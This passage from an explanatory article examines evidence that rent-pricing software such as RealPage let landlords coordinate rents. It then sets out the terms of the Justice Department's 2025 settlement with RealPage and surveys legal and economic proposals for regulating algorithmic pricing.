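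A recession helps distinguish a better response to demand from coordination between landlords. Software that responds quickly should cut rents sooner and keep more flats occupied, while coordination should delay rent cuts and leave more flats empty. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. This is good evidence that the software improved landlords' response to demand. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings with the software had higher rents and more empty flats, which fits both explanations.

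Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more landlords used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. A better response to demand would have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction, so it can't explain this pattern alone, but higher local costs might.

To account for landlords' costs, they estimated how renters in ten cities choose between flats. From this they calculated the markup landlords would add if each maximised its own profit, and the markup if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a landlord's costs. Under the correct assumption about how landlords set rents, unexplained differences in costs should be unrelated to things that affect only markups, such as how closely competing buildings resemble the landlord's own.

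For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit model fitted the data better for both RealPage's users (test statistic 2.93) and LRO's users (2.67). Values above 1.96 count as significant. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups, though it may have missed some.

Coordination raised rents in 2019 by an estimated $25 per flat per month. That is a little under 2% of the average rent in the ten-city sample, which was $1,431 according to Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference. For the 4.2 million flats whose landlords use the software, the increase comes to about $1.25 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim give $1.5 billion, but that doesn't match their own monthly total of $105 million. If RealPage's original customers and LRO's all coordinated, the increase would be about $53 per flat per month.

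One reason the estimate is small, according to a PYMNTS article, is that nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so landlords gain less by coordinating. Average occupancy in the ten cities was about 95%.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, so they can't say how the coordination arose. RealPage has said it uses pooled rents to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, but it isn't publicly known whether its calculation uses the sensitivity that one landlord faces or the joint sensitivity that all its clients face together. In the two-seller market, using the joint sensitivity would raise the price from 3.33 to 5.

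The software might also have been designed to maximise joint profit, or it might have reached high rents through trial and error. Calder-Wang and Kim also mention demand models that ignore competitors and price experiments correlated between landlords. Several of these explanations don't require pooled data.

### The RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing and monopolies, and added six large landlords in January 2025. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats model training separately from "runtime operation", which includes computing a price. Its main limits concern private data from buildings with other owners:

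- **Computing a price:** RealPage must stop using these data, current or historical, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own.
- **Training:** The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases.
- **Rents:** RealPage may use even old rents to train only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew after their landlord has approved a renewal offer.
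- **Location:** Models trained on these data may not identify differences between areas smaller than the whole country. Three models that predict applications and renewals may identify differences between states.

The rule on active leases can make RealPage wait longer than 12 months. If a tenant signs a two-year lease in January 2026, RealPage would normally have to wait until the lease ended to use its data. Under the judgment, however, a lease no longer counts as active if it comes from a copy of the database at least 16 months old. A copy made in February 2026 could therefore supply the data for a model that RealPage introduces in June 2027.

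Two rules deal with landlords who start from the same model. A new building has little data, so RealPage may use data from a building in another metropolitan area until the new one has two years of records. It may not use the same data for competing owners in one area, or give their buildings the same artificial demand curve. Without these rules, two new buildings could have similar rents before either had any data from its own tenants.

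The judgment also requires RealPage to let landlords reject its recommendations and bars it from rewarding them for accepting one. Any built-in limit on daily price changes must allow equal percentage increases and decreases. RealPage may still use public information, including advertised rents.

The Justice Department selects a monitor, subject to the court's approval, to check that RealPage complies. RealPage must also cooperate in the case against landlords that used its software, according to the department's announcement.

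A federal judge approved the settlement in 2026, and a July court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered. WSOC-TV reported at the time of the approval that North Carolina's separate case against RealPage was continuing. Landlords have settled too. On 2 March, the judge approved the federal agreement with Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, according to Fowler's *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit* (2026). In June, the court approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and another landlord, LivCor, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

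Hotel cases have gone differently. Trial courts dismissed claims against hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, partly because the hotels had adopted the software years apart and hadn't promised to follow its advice. An appeals court upheld the Las Vegas decision in 2025, after the plaintiffs dropped their appeal on the hub-and-spoke claim. *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026) reports that the Atlantic City decision has since been reversed and links the reversal to the use of private data.

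### What the data limits can and cannot prevent

Without competitors' current records, the software can no longer detect a rent cut from their signed leases and help other landlords respond. Advertised rents will still show some cuts, but not privately negotiated discounts or the number of applicants.

The age limit slows the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. This year's recommendations affect this year's rents, which can enter the training data once they are old enough. Waiting a year also doesn't remove any omitted-variable bias in the data.

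Limits on pooling competitors' data don't apply to sellers who learn separately, from public prices or their own sales, to set prices above the competitive level. Under the RealPage settlement, other vendors can also still use the methods that RealPage has given up, unless another case or law stops them.

There is still good reason to treat shared vendors differently. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares markets where algorithms can and can't respond to changes in a rival's demand. Sharing this information makes sellers' prices more correlated, especially when one vendor designs all the algorithms. Sharing lowers expected welfare when sellers use the same vendor but raises it when each designs its own algorithm. A ban on all sharing could therefore do harm in markets where sellers build their own software.

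### Proposals for wider rules

Some legal scholars want the law to go further. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that an unlawful agreement need not involve private information, so a settlement that restricts only private data may solve only part of the problem. McQuade (2025) argues that current law doesn't adequately cover arrangements like RealPage's, and proposes new laws aimed at their critical features. Marty and Warin (2025) discuss making competitors use different vendors or separate systems. Experiments give this idea some support, because high prices collapsed when separately trained programs competed with each other. But the high prices returned when the programs could keep learning.

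California and New York both enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and the US Senate received a bill called the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticises these measures for trying to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. It proves that, in some games, algorithms that make full use of what they learn cannot avoid producing useful information about each other.

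In a simplified example from the proof, conditions change halfway through 100 rounds. No single fixed choice would earn more than 0 points, but a learner earns at least 25 if it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one choice with another. To earn this much, it has to adjust its choices as conditions change. In a market, those changes would come from other learners' behaviour, so a ban on all information about that behaviour would rule out some good learning methods.

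This argument is strong against a blanket ban but weak against limits on pooled private records, because a vendor's collection of signed leases isn't an unavoidable result of competitors reacting to each other in a market. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of systems that combine competitors' sensitive data.

Gardner and Londoño, who write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argue that existing law is enough. They point out that small firms can't easily afford their own pricing systems, so shared software can help them compete with larger ones. They would rather make it easier for competitors to enter a market, for example by relaxing the zoning rules that limit new housing.

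*The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* (Harrington, 2025) finds existing law inadequate but warns that some proposed remedies overlook the software's benefits and may not prevent the harm. The rental evidence supports taking those benefits seriously, because tenants would probably have paid more during the recession if a rule had kept their landlords from using the software at all.
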